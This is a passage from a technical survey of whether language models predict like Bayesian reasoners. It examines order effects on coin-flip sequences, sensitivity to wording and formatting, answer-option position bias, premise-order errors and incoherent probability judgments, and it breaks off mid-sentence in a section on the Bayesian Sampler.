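The researchers tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4 on three kinds of generated data. The first was coin flips that landed on 1 with probability 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The second was numbers from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with variance 1 and a mean of −1, 0 or 1. The third was patient records that listed whether each person had a fever and whether they had an invented disease, which affected 70% of those with a fever and 30% of the rest. Every prompt stated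 that the data were independent and identically distributed. The models continued each list, and the researchers compared the continuations with those of a Bayesian predictor with a vague prior.

To check for drift, they subtracted the average of the second half of the new values from the average of the first half, which should give about zero. To check correlation, they tested whether each new value was as closely related to the next one as to one several steps later. Finally, they estimated the coin's bias from each continuation and measured how much the estimates varied. This variation reflects the model's uncertainty about the bias, and it should halve when the number of observed tosses quadruples.

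After observing 50 tosses, most models passed the first two checks when they generated 25 more. The main exception was GPT-4, which failed on two of the three coins. Models failed more often when they generated 100 tosses. The researchers also had the open models generate ten times as many tosses as they were given, and the share of 1s kept rising. The researchers had expected problems in long runs because small errors add up. For example, a model with a 1% chance of losing the pattern at each toss would lose it in 63% of runs of 100. Long runs are therefore weaker evidence about how a model learns from the tosses it was given.

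The models failed more clearly on the Gaussian data. When the mean was −1 and the models generated 50 numbers after seeing 100, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the martingale property, although models often passed when the mean was 0. GPT-3.5 failed because its numbers had a variance of only 0.71, when the prompt gave the variance as 1. A Bayesian's predictions must have a variance above 1 because they also reflect uncertainty about the mean, so no prior over the mean can produce 0.71. On the patient records, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both departed from the Bayesian reference.

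On the fair coin, the uncertainty of Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 shrank too slowly as they saw more tosses, while Mistral-7B and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the right rate. GPT-3.5 was also too certain after few tosses. A strong prior close to the true bias would explain this early certainty but not GPT-3.5's excess uncertainty later, because such a prior would keep the uncertainty small.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generally did worst, and they were the only models tested that had received instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests. Falck and colleagues suggest that this training made in-context learning less Bayesian. The evidence for this is weak, because it comes from only two models and GPT-3.5 did best on the Gaussian drift check.

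### What order effects cost

Chlon and colleagues accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian prediction on exchangeable data, but count them only by the log loss they add. They separate this cost from other errors as follows. Let b be the Bayesian prediction, q_g the model's prediction when the examples are in order g, and q̄ the average of q_g over all the orders. Then

average of KL(b ‖ q_g) = KL(b ‖ q̄) + J

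J is the average extra log loss from reading the examples in one randomly chosen order instead of averaging the predictions over all orders. It is never negative, because the logarithm is concave, and it is zero only if every order gives the same prediction.

Three heads and one tail can occur in four orders, for which the fading-count predictor puts the probability that the next toss is heads at 0.65, 0.67, 0.70 and 0.72. The Bayesian prediction is 0.67 for all four. Averaged over the orders, the fading-count predictor's excess loss is 0.0033 bits, and about 70% of that is J. The Bayesian predictor's own expected loss on this toss is 0.92 bits, so a swing of seven percentage points adds very little loss.

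Chlon and colleagues then measured the excess loss of Qwen2.5 models over a Bayesian predictor on lists of 0s and 1s. The Bayesian predictor used a standard prior that somewhat favours lopsided coins. They mixed 1% of a uniform guess into the models' predictions to prevent infinite losses. After 256 flips, the excess loss was 0.020 bits per flip for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 for the 14-billion-parameter model. With four symbols instead of two, it was 0.039 and 0.022.

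Even these small excess losses allow large order effects. The paper proves that the average squared difference between the predictions for two orders is at most twice the excess loss in nats. For 0.020 bits, this allows a typical difference of up to 17 percentage points. The excess also represents a lot of unused evidence. Unless the coin is very lopsided, a Bayesian who has seen n flips has a loss about 0.72/n bits per flip higher than someone who knows the coin's bias. By that approximation, the 7-billion model after 256 flips predicts about as well as a Bayesian who has seen 32, and the 14-billion model about as well as one who has seen 52.

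Any method that counts heads will do well after 256 flips, so a low excess there doesn't show that a model is Bayesian. Chlon and colleagues therefore compared the models with a frequency estimate, which predicts heads at the rate observed so far. The table uses the models' predictions averaged over orders, and its last column shows how much closer the model was to the Bayesian prediction than to the frequency estimate.

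| Flips seen | Model size (billions) | Distance from Bayesian (bits) | Closer to Bayesian by (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 and 14 | 0.011 and 0.019 | 0.134 and 0.147 |
| 16 | 7 and 14 | 0.015 and 0.012 | 0.007 and 0.007 |
| 64 | 7 and 14 | 0.009 and 0.009 | 0.002 and 0.002 |
| 256 | 7 and 14 | 0.002 and 0.001 | 0.000 and 0.000 |

After four heads in a row, a frequency estimate gives tails a probability of zero, but the models do not. With more data, the frequency estimate and the reference agree, so the comparison cannot distinguish them. A frequency estimate that adds one to each count is about as close to the models as the reference is, but this estimate is itself the Bayesian prediction for a uniform prior.

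The last row also suggests where the excess comes from. Averaging over orders brought the 7-billion-parameter model to 0.002 bits from the reference, against 0.020 for a single order. These are KL divergences taken in opposite directions, so they are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that order effects account for most of the model's excess after 256 flips.

The excess loss is larger on harder tasks. In one task, the model had to predict the second digit of a new pair after seeing pairs of digits related by a noisy straight line. After 100 pairs, the excess was 0.13 bits for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.16 for the larger one, and with two input digits it was about 0.32 for both. These figures include errors unrelated to order. Order alone added little loss on 1,200 questions from the MMLU benchmark, each preceded by eight worked examples. Averaging over 16 orders lowered the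 log loss only from 0.7235 to 0.7212 and left accuracy unchanged. But when the prompt contained retrieved passages in arbitrary order, averaging lowered the loss by 0.104 nats per token for Qwen2.5-7B, ten times the reduction for Llama-3.1-8B. The log-loss argument can therefore justify tolerating order effects in some models and tasks, but researchers have to measure them in each case.

### Position numbers

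To test whether the positional encoding causes the order effects, Chlon and colleagues changed only the position numbers in Qwen2.5-7B, not its weights or the text. In one condition the numbering restarted at every example, so the numbers indicated the order of tokens within an example but not the example's place in the list.

On lists of 16 examples from a Bayesian prediction task, restarting the position numbers cut the variance of the predictions across orders by a factor of 21 but raised the log loss from 0.616 to 0.636. The loss can rise because the model never saw such numbering in training. In a control task where the first example carried special meaning, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66. A model trained on ordinary text needs information about position, and it apparently keeps using it when the order of the examples doesn't matter.

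Chlon and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on coin tosses, with four kinds of positional encoding and with none. The variance of the predictions across orders was zero up to rounding error without an encoding, and between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶ with an encoding. They conclude that order sensitivity comes from the encoding, not the transformer architecture.

That conclusion goes too far. The model without an encoding pooled all the tokens before predicting, which makes its output independent of order by design. A left-to-right language model processes each token using only the tokens before it, so order can affect its output even without a positional encoding. Also, the variance in Qwen2.5-7B was 0.005, thousands of times higher than in any of the small models. The positional encoding makes order effects possible, but a small model trained only on data whose order doesn't matter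 learns to ignore the encoding almost completely. Qwen2.5's larger order effects seem more likely to come from its training on text in which order usually matters, although the models also differ in scale and architecture.

Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states contain the counts that a Bayesian predictor would need. A linear regression on these states recovered the number of 1s and the length of the list almost perfectly. The researchers also replaced a small part of the hidden state with the corresponding part from a prompt with different counts, and the prediction moved more than 85% of the way to the model's prediction for that other prompt. Replacing a random part of the same size had no such effect. The model therefore uses the counts, which don't depend on order, but its prediction also depends on something else.

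### Coin flips and repeated answers in later tests

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, reached a more favourable conclusion than Falck and colleagues. They measured the probability of heads in open models such as Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Before seeing any tosses, every model favoured heads. When a prompt stated the coin's bias, the base models largely ignored it and kept giving heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. An ideal predictor of human text could share the initial preference, since people may write "heads" more often than "tails", but it should respond to the stated bias. Listing actual tosses in the prompt worked better. Three tosses helped considerably, though even 100 did not make the predictions fully match the coin's bias.

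The team also fed the models 100 tosses from a coin that landed heads 75% of the time for the first half and 25% for the second. A Bayesian predictor that counts all tosses equally did not match the models' predictions well, but one with fading counts, like the predictor described earlier, fitted much better. The best-fitting fading factor was 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.47 for its instruction-tuned version. These factors cap the total count at about eight and two tosses, however long the list. Gupta and colleagues report that tuned models generally discount earlier tosses faster. This was true of Llama and Gemma, but the tuned Mistral had a factor of 0.91, against 0.69 for the base model.

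These results help to explain why the martingale tests can fail to detect order dependence. A predictor with fading counts would pass the drift and correlation checks because it has the martingale property, even though the order of the tosses strongly affects its predictions. It would fail the spread check, because its uncertainty stops shrinking once the total count reaches the cap. Llama-2-7B fits this pattern, since it mostly passed the coin checks on short continuations but lost its uncertainty too slowly. However, nobody has fitted fading counts to the models and data of the 2024 study.

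In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested seven instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The models saw 100 coin tosses one at a time in a conversation and predicted the next toss after each one. Smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to one half. Larger models distinguished better between the coins, but their predictions often moved too far towards 0 or 1, while the Bayesian reference stayed moderate. Presenting the same tosses in a single prompt gave visibly different predictions, especially in the smaller models.

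The overshooting may be partly due to the question the model was asked. Wagner and Abend consider naming the more likely side the right response to a request for a prediction, and the experiment doesn't distinguish a model that always does this from one that overestimates the bias.

A newer martingale test uses ordinary multiple-choice questions instead of coin flips. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question many times in a row, with its earlier answers left in the prompt. They computed the probability of each option directly, which avoids sampling noise. The average prediction drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Placing five answers from separate runs in the prompt beforehand removed most of the drift. Fine-tuning the model to make its early predictions match its later ones reduced the drift further,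 in both this model and OLMo-3-7B.

As Kim and colleagues note, a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property. A model could satisfy even the full property by repeating its first answer forever, however bad that answer was. Besides reducing drift, the answers from separate runs restored Llama's accuracy on one benchmark. Without them, repeated answering lowered accuracy from 78% to 50%, and with five of them it returned to 78%. The early drift was therefore part of a real loss of quality, caused by the unusual request to answer repeatedly. The fine-tuning shows that the architecture allows much more stable predictions, but it did not consistently improve calibration, the match between stated confidence and the rate of correct answers.

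### A Bayesian who thinks that order may matter

All of these tests compare a model with a Bayesian who is certain that order is irrelevant, but an ideal predictor of human text would not be certain of this. Its prior covers every kind of list of heads and tails that people write, including exercises, patterns, records of tosses in which someone swapped the coin, and sequences made up to look random. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) cites the consistent finding that people regard long streaks as less random than they are, and sequences that alternate too often as more random than genuinely random ones. The paper also describes a Bayesian account of how people judge randomness, which compares the probability of a sequence of length n under a fair coin, 2⁻ⁿ, with its probability under the shortest program that would print it.

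Giving even a small probability to a hypothesis in which order matters can change a Bayesian's predictions substantially. Suppose that a Bayesian gives 99% weight to a coin with a uniformly distributed bias and 1% to a list that alternates, with heads and tails equally likely to come first. After H H H H T T T T, the alternating pattern is impossible and the probability of heads on the next toss is 0.50. H T H T H T H T has the same counts, but its probability is 1/630 under the coin hypothesis and 1/2 under the alternating one. The weight of the alternating hypothesis therefore rises to 76%, and the probability of heads is 0.88 for the next toss but 0.12 for the one after it, which also violates the martingale property.

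Falck and colleagues argue that all reasonable priors lead to nearly the same test results once there is enough data, so a failure counts against every reasonable Bayesian. Their theorem covers priors over the coin's bias, but not priors that give some weight to sources in which order matters. The tests therefore count only against a Bayesian who has ruled out such sources. The same objection applies to Gupta and colleagues' result, since giving less weight to old tosses is sensible if the coin may change, and in their experiment it did change.

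The prompts in the 2024 tests said that the data were independent and identically distributed, which should have removed most of the doubt about whether they were. Some doubt would remain for a predictor of human text, because a writer may make that claim and then invent the numbers. This could also explain the variance of 0.71 in GPT-3.5's Gaussian numbers, if people who invent such numbers keep them too close to the mean. The steady rise in the share of 1s is harder to explain this way, because nothing in the prompt or in human habits obviously favours 1 increasingly as a list grows.

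More data should separate the two explanations, because genuine coin tosses are evidence against any source that imitates them badly. One such source is a person who invents tosses and switches sides 60% of the time. Each toss of a fair coin lowers the log-odds of this source, relative to a fair coin, by 0.03 bits on average, so 256 tosses lower its odds by a factor of nearly 200. Under a broad prior, most order effects should therefore fade on long, genuinely random lists. In Qwen2.5, order still seems to account for most of the excess loss after 256 flips. This favours the view that the model makes an error, although a prior could still include sources that take longer to rule out, such as a coin whose bias drifts slowly.

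If models imitated people who invent random sequences, a run of heads should make them expect tails. With fading counts, a run of heads instead makes heads more likely. The fitted fading factors are therefore more consistent with an assumption that the coin's bias changes, or with a plain preference for recent tokens, than with imitation of invented randomness. However, the list that produced them had long stretches dominated by one side, which would itself have been evidence that a person had not invented it.

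A direct test would compare the log loss of single-order and order-averaged predictions on lists produced by a random number generator and on lists written by people. If order sensitivity reflects knowledge of how people write, single-order predictions should have lower log loss on the human lists, and predictions should differ less between orders when the model is told that a machine shuffled the list. If order sensitivity is a defect, averaging should reduce log loss on both kinds of list. None of the studies described here ran this comparison.

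Training on suitable data can rule out a broad prior as the explanation for a model's failures. Falck and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller GPT-3 on 10,000 lists of coin tosses, drawing a new bias uniformly for each list, so that the model could learn that order carries no information. The fine-tuned model came closer to satisfying the martingale property but still failed some of the checks. The smaller GPT-3 was the weakest model in the study, so a stronger one might have passed. Small transformers trained only on data with a known posterior offer a cleaner test.

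## Answers that change with wording, premise order and answer options

A coin toss has two outcomes, and a researcher can calculate the right prediction for the next toss. But in ordinary language, people can word the same question or the same answer in many ways, so a model's answers can look inconsistent even when its predictions are right.

Suppose a sentence breaks off just before the name of a piece of furniture, and people would finish it with "sofa" 35% of the time, "couch" 25% and "chair" 40%. The ideal predictor gives the words exactly these probabilities. "Chair" is the most likely word, but a sofa is the most likely object, because "sofa" and "couch" mean the same thing and their probabilities add up to 60%. A researcher who takes the most probable word as the model's answer will wrongly record "chair", even though the predictor's probabilities are correct.

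### Synonyms that share the probability

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) call this competition between strings with the same meaning "surface form competition". It distorts multiple-choice tests because the list of options usually contains only one of the possible wordings of an answer. One question asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the only sensible option is "whirlpool bath". The model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which is a good answer but not on the list. GPT-3 also chooses "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but chooses "Canada" if the other option reads "U.S. of A."

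Their remedy is to divide out how common each string is in general:

score(answer) = P(answer | question) / P(answer | generic prompt)

The generic prompt is a short lead-in such as "because". For the largest GPT-3, this raised accuracy on the CommonsenseQA benchmark from 61.0% to 66.7%, but lowered it on some other benchmarks.

Holtzman and colleagues tested whether competition was the cause by reversing the questions. Instead of scoring "it was 3 AM" as a reason why a bar closed, they scored "the bar closed" after each of the two candidate reasons, such as "it was 3 AM so". The scored string is then the same for both reasons, so their wordings don't compete for probability. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30 AM" lowered the log-probability from about −16 to −20 in the original direction but left it at about −12 in the reversed one. However, the reversal raised accuracy for only four of eight models.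 It lowered the largest model's accuracy from 85.2% to 83.6%, while division raised it to 89.2%. Competition therefore can't be the whole reason why division helps, unless the reversed sentences were awkward enough to hide the benefit, as Holtzman and colleagues suspect.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) showed in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* when probability assigned to synonyms of the options could change a model's choice. If the total probability of all strings that are not options is smaller than the gap between the top two options, counting synonyms could not change the choice. With two options at 0.55 and 0.35, the other strings total 0.10 and the gap is 0.20, so the choice is safe. With "chair" at 0.40 and "sofa" at 0.35, the other strings total 0.25 and the gap is only 0.05, so counting synonyms could change the choice.

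Listing lettered options in the prompt and asking for the letter put nearly all the probability on the options in all six models tested. For the instruction-tuned models, two worked examples were enough to limit competition from synonyms to at most 5% of answers. Putting more probability on the options did not always improve accuracy, and dividing each option's probability by its probability after a generic prompt then usually lowered the strongest models' accuracy. Synonyms are therefore a poor explanation for the instability that researchers find in tests with lettered options.

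### Wording as evidence about the writer

Wording is also evidence about who the writer is, and a simple example shows how large its effect should be. Suppose a botanist and a cook write equally many sentences about tomatoes. The botanist uses the Latin name, *Solanum lycopersicum*, in 40% of them and the cook in 1%. The botanist calls the tomato a fruit 90% of the time and the cook 20%, and otherwise each calls it a vegetable.

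| Name in the prompt | Weight on the botanist | Probability of "fruit" |
|---|---|---|
| *Solanum lycopersicum* | 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.01) = 0.98 | 0.88 |
| tomato | 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.99) = 0.38 | 0.46 |

Both names refer to the same plant, but the ideal predictor's answers for them differ by 42 percentage points. A predictor that ignored the name would assign a probability of 0.55 each time, and its average log loss would be about 0.09 bits higher.

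Such an effect is limited, because the prediction always lies between the probabilities for the two writers, here 0.2 and 0.9. The name should make no difference to a question that both would answer the same way, such as whether tomatoes contain seeds. The Latin name also adds nothing once the prompt states that a botanist is writing, because it mattered only as a clue to the writer.

Some sensitivity to wording is hard to explain in this way. *MemToC* (2026) tested whether small open models keep their own answer when a software tool returns a wrong one. Across three wordings of the same questions, the rate at which each model kept its answer varied by 7 to 15 percentage points, and the ranking of the models changed. Qwen2.5-7B kept its answer most often with the reference wording and least often with one of the paraphrases. Even if a paraphrase is evidence of a different kind of writer,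 it is not clear why that should affect whether to trust a tool. Paraphrasing the prompts also changed both the scores and the ranking of models in a study of 20 models on 39 tasks, cited in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026).

### Formatting

Punctuation and spacing carry less information than wording. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) wrote a grammar of equivalent prompt formats that differ in separators, capitalization, spacing and numbering style. They applied ten random formats to each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and measured the spread, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst formats.

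The median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76. A wider search over 320 formats with GPT-3.5 found a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. On a task of sorting passages by four types of stereotype, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.

The spread compares only the best and worst formats, so it overstates the effect of a typical change. When Sclar and colleagues changed one feature at a time, accuracy moved by at least five percentage points in 24% of cases if the model's reply had to match the expected answer exactly. The figure was 11% when they scored the valid answer to which the model gave the highest probability. Part of the effect therefore seems to come from the scoring, since exact matching counts a reply in an unexpected form as wrong.

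The rest is hard to defend as inference about the writer. Random guessing among four labels would score 25%, so a model that scores 4.3% does worse than one with no information. An ideal predictor would score this low only if people who use colons tended to classify passages badly. Models that had learned such habits from similar web text should also agree on which formats help, but Sclar and colleagues found only a weak correlation between models.

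These models are now old, but the review *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) argues that instruction tuning changed the form of the sensitivity without removing it. Researchers have measured sensitivity to answer options in much newer models.

### The order and labels of answer options

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, ran the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU four times per model, with the right answer always at option A in the first run, then at B, C and D in the others. The table shows the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst positions for five of their eight models, with extended thinking switched off.

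| Model | Direct answer | Direct, five worked examples | Step by step | Step by step, five worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have less position bias, but this holds only when the smallest model is compared with the rest. Among the others, the average gap over the four prompts shows no clear trend with size, at 3.8 points for Qwen3-32B and 4.4 for GPT-5.2. Writing out the reasoning helped nearly all the models, but not GPT-5.2. The bias was often larger in other languages. With step-by-step answers, GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points in Chinese but only 6.0 in Arabic, so a shortage of training text in those languages is unlikely to be the explanation.

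An ideal predictor could mildly prefer certain letters, because people who write exams may not spread the right answers evenly. Suppose they put 30% of them at B and divide the rest equally among the other three letters. This multiplies the odds of B against any other letter by 1.29, enough to overturn a 55 to 45 preference for another option but not a 60 to 40 one. Unbalanced worked examples are also evidence about where the right answers fall, and Li and colleagues suspect that they worsen the bias in some models. But five examples could hardly justify a 57-point gap for a predictor familiar with exams.

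When language models write multiple-choice questions, nearly all of them place too few correct answers at D, according to *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026). Otherwise, model families differ, with Llama models favouring A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models B, and Gemini models B and C. A rational preference for particular letters or positions should vanish once the prompt states that the options have been shuffled. *GYROval* (2026) reports that this does not eliminate the bias, and that the bias attaches to the letter more than to the position, though researchers still dispute this second finding.

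A model's accuracy can look stable across answer positions even when its answers to individual questions change. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, rotated the options of each question through every position and counted how often the model switched options. The table compares this flip rate with the model's error rate on 1,140 MMLU questions and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

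| Model | MMLU, wrong | MMLU, flipped | ARC, wrong | ARC, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 18.2% | 20.3% | 4.2% | 6.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.5% | 22.5% | 5.5% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.7% | 31.2% | 10.6% | 14.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.9% | 54.7% | 22.8% | 30.0% |

Claude Haiku's accuracy was almost the same at every position, yet rotating the options changed more than a fifth of its MMLU answers. When Llama reasoned before answering, its accuracy varied much less across positions, but its flip rate fell only from 54.7% to 53.3%. Li and colleagues found small accuracy gaps between positions in models with step-by-step reasoning, but this does not show that individual answers stay the same when the options are reordered.

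Models with more errors generally flipped more often, as they would if they changed their answers mainly when unsure. Claude Haiku was an exception, making fewer errors than GPT-4.1 mini on MMLU but flipping slightly more often. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) also reports that flips follow a model's uncertainty, while the preference for some letters follows a prior over the symbols. A flip between nearly tied options is less serious than it looks, because a shift from 51% to 49% changes the chosen letter but hardly changes the prediction or its log loss. But near-ties probably don't explain every flip, since GPT-4.1 mini would then have to be nearly undecided on a fifth of the questions, which seems a lot for a model that answers 82% of them correctly. A few flips also come from the questions themselves, because 78 of the MMLU questions contained an option such as "all of the above", which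 refers to the other options and so makes less sense when it comes first.

### The order of premises

If A implies B, B implies C, and A is true, then C is true, whatever order the three statements come in. *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether order affects language models, using puzzles built from nonsense words, such as "If duve, then dax". Each proof needed between 4 and 12 rules, and some puzzles also included irrelevant rules. Each puzzle came in five orders, from the order in which the proof uses the rules to the exact reverse. The model had to write out the proof, and a proof with any invalid step was marked wrong. The results for puzzles with 12 rules and no irrelevant ones were as follows:

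| Model | Order of the proof | Three shuffled orders | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5% | 76.0–84.5% | 84.0% |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0% | 59.5–74.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0% | 0.5–2.0% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5% | 0.0–0.5% | 0.5% |

Every model did best when the rules were listed in the order the proof uses them. PaLM 2-L's accuracy fell 30 points when that order was reversed, and the two weaker models lost more than 40 points on other puzzle sizes. The most common error was stating a fact that was neither given nor proved. GPT-4-turbo did this in 1.5% of its proofs when the rules followed the order of the proof, and in 10% to 12.5% when they did not. Chen and colleagues explain that models tend to use the rules in the order they are listed, and invent the missing fact when the next rule does not yet apply.

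People find some premise orders easier too, so a predictor of human text would show some effect. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reversing the premises stopped many models from committing fallacies that people also commit, and order affects human reasoners similarly. But the psychological studies that Chen and colleagues cite found no significant effect for the simple inference in these puzzles, from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q". The comparison is loose, because those studies varied whether facts came before or after rules, rather than shuffling a dozen rules.

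The worst order also differs between models. GPT-4-turbo usually did better with the rules in reverse order than with shuffled rules, while PaLM 2-L generally did worst with reverse order. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of generalisations that allow exceptions, putting the specific premise before the general one raised Code Llama 13B's score on one type of inference from 0% to about 80% but lowered GPT-4 Turbo's. If the models were imitating a common human weakness, the effects would tend to go in the same direction.

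The cause of these premise-order errors is not settled. Chen and colleagues suggest the left-to-right design, the training objective and the mix of training data as possible causes. The left-to-right design alone does not make the errors inevitable, because a model writing a proof can attend to every premise at every step. The errors would be consistent with a habit of using premises in the order given, which models could learn from text that introduces facts when they become relevant to an explanation.

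In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues reordered the sentences of 220 school arithmetic problems, and GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0%. Random reordering would probably cause a smaller drop, because they found candidates by searching for orders on which a model failed. Some of the new versions are misleading. In one, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills, spends half of the remaining bills after getting home, triples his money and changes it into $5 bills. The last statement is that he lost 10 bills while getting home. The right answer is 240 bills, because the loss came first, but the models subtracted the 10 bills at the end and answered 290. Many readers would make the same mistake, since people usually tell stories in the order of events.

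Newer models' answers still depend on how a question is presented. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5 on shuffled chains of comparisons, with some comparisons reworded equivalently by changing "before" to "after" and swapping the names. GPT-5 scored 90.5% when the reworded comparisons came from the end of the chain and 82.8% when they came from random places in it, although the problems, premise order and number of reworded comparisons were the same. In *Lost in Reordering* (2026), rearranging groups of words within Hindi arithmetic questions, which is meant to preserve their meaning, lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score from 84.0% to 73.6% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 56.6% to 25.4%.

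A model's hidden states can also vary with the order of the premises while its answers stay correct. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, gave 16 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters lists of rules such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2 and asked for values such as G(F(3)). Tao presented each of 100 problems in the same 50 orders. For each model, Tao grouped the hidden states by order and divided the variation between the groups' averages by the variation within groups. A high ratio means the states differ clearly from one order to another.

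More accurate models had higher ratios, with rank correlations of 0.86, 0.73 and 0.62 in three versions of the task, though the last became inconclusive after Tao controlled for model size. The "order-invariant answers" of the title are the correct answers, which the task is designed to keep the same in every order. Accuracy averaged over 50 orders cannot be used to tell whether a model's own answer stayed the same, so the result does not contradict Chen and colleagues. It is, however, evidence against treating order-sensitive hidden states as the defect. A model has to find the rules in the prompt to follow a chain of them, and keeping track of where they are may help.

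### Sorting the effects

Two checks separate the harmless effects from the real failures. The first is to add up the probabilities of all answers with the same meaning and compare the full distributions instead of the top answers. Any difference that disappears came from how the answers were read out. The second, for differences that remain, is to ask whether people who would write the two versions of the prompt would also answer differently, and by as much. If so, the dependence is rational. It should then fade when the prompt states outright what the wording only implied, and models trained on similar text should shift in the same direction. Any difference that neither check explains counts as a real failure.

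| Effect | Verdict | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Chair" beats "sofa" | Faulty read-out | Adding "couch" to "sofa" reverses the result |
| *Solanum lycopersicum* or "tomato" | Rational | The two writers answer differently |
| Colons in the prompt | Real failure, partly read-out | Accuracy far below chance; models disagree on the best format |
| Order and letters of options | Real failure, partly read-out | Near-ties explain some flips; the bias survives a statement that the options are shuffled |
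| Shuffled logical rules | Real failure | The proofs contain invented facts |
| Shuffled story problems | Partly rational | Sentence order normally signals the order of events |
| Order-sensitive hidden states | No inconsistency | The standard applies to predictions |

The second step needs human data that researchers seldom collect. For the logic puzzles, they could ask people to write proofs from the same shuffled rules. If people invented facts in a tenth of their proofs, as GPT-4-turbo did, a good predictor of their writing would have to invent them too, and the conclusion about premise order would change. The same steps apply to probabilities that a model writes out as numbers, which also vary with the wording of the question.

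## Stated probabilities that do not add up

When asked for the probability of an event, a language model writes a number token by token, like any other text. Nothing in its design makes the numbers it writes for rain and for no rain add up to 100%. If it answers 50% to one question and 60% to the other, its claims about the weather contradict each other, even though its token probabilities remain coherent.

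An ideal predictor of human text might also contradict itself in this way. Its own probabilities are coherent, but when it writes a number, it is predicting what a person would answer, and people's probability judgments are often incoherent. In a well-known example, people read about a politically active woman called Linda and judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. Showing that a model falls short of the ideal predictor therefore requires comparing its violations with people's, not only counting them.

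### Sums that should come to zero

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, borrowed a method that psychologists had developed for people. It combines several judgments about two events, A and B, into a sum that any coherent judge must bring to zero. Three such sums are

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) + P(A and B) − P(A or B)

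The first is zero because P(A) + P(B) counts the overlap between the events twice and P(A or B) counts it once. The other two are zero because they add up non-overlapping parts that make up "A or B" and then subtract the whole. A researcher can compute these sums without knowing how likely the events really are.

The first sum adds two terms and subtracts two, the second adds one more term than it subtracts, and the third adds two more. If a judge overstates every probability by 0.1, the errors cancel in the first sum but add 0.1 to the second and 0.2 to the third. People's answers show this pattern. On average, their sums are near zero when the numbers of added and subtracted terms are equal, positive when there is one extra added term, and about twice as large when there are two.

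Zhu and Griffiths tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2 on 24 pairs of events. Half were about the weather, such as whether a randomly chosen day in England in 2025 would be rainy or cold. The rest were mostly about politics and society, such as whether Britain and Greece would have left the EU by 2025. Each event or combination of events had its own prompt, and the models had to reply with only a number between 0 and 1.

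All four models deviated from zero in the same pattern as humans, and the deviation was larger the more the added terms outnumbered the subtracted ones. The larger model in each family deviated less on average, but none of the four was coherent.

The researchers also asked each question five times with random sampling. A model's answers varied most when their average was near 0.5 and least when it was near 0 or 1. People's answers show the same inverted-U relationship between mean and variance.

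Zhu and Griffiths conclude that these patterns are probably inherent in autoregressive models. Their experiment cannot establish this, because it tested only four models, all of them autoregressive. Later evidence also counts against it. According to a study cited in *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026), the newer model GPT-5 gives probabilities for an event and its negation that sum to 1 almost perfectly.

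### Small samples and a prior

To explain the patterns, Zhu and Griffiths turned to the Bayesian Sampler, a model of human judgment. It assumes that someone judging the chance of rain recalls or imagines a few days and counts the rainy ones. Because a small sample can mislead, the person combines it with a prior, which works like adding β rainy days and β dry days to the sample. If x of the N sampled days are rainy, the judged probability is (x + β)/(N + 2β). With β = 1, this is the Bayesian prediction that a coin will land heads after x heads in N flips, if all biases were equally likely beforehand.

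Let θ be the person's underlying probability of rain, the rate at which imagined days turn out rainy. The judgment then has

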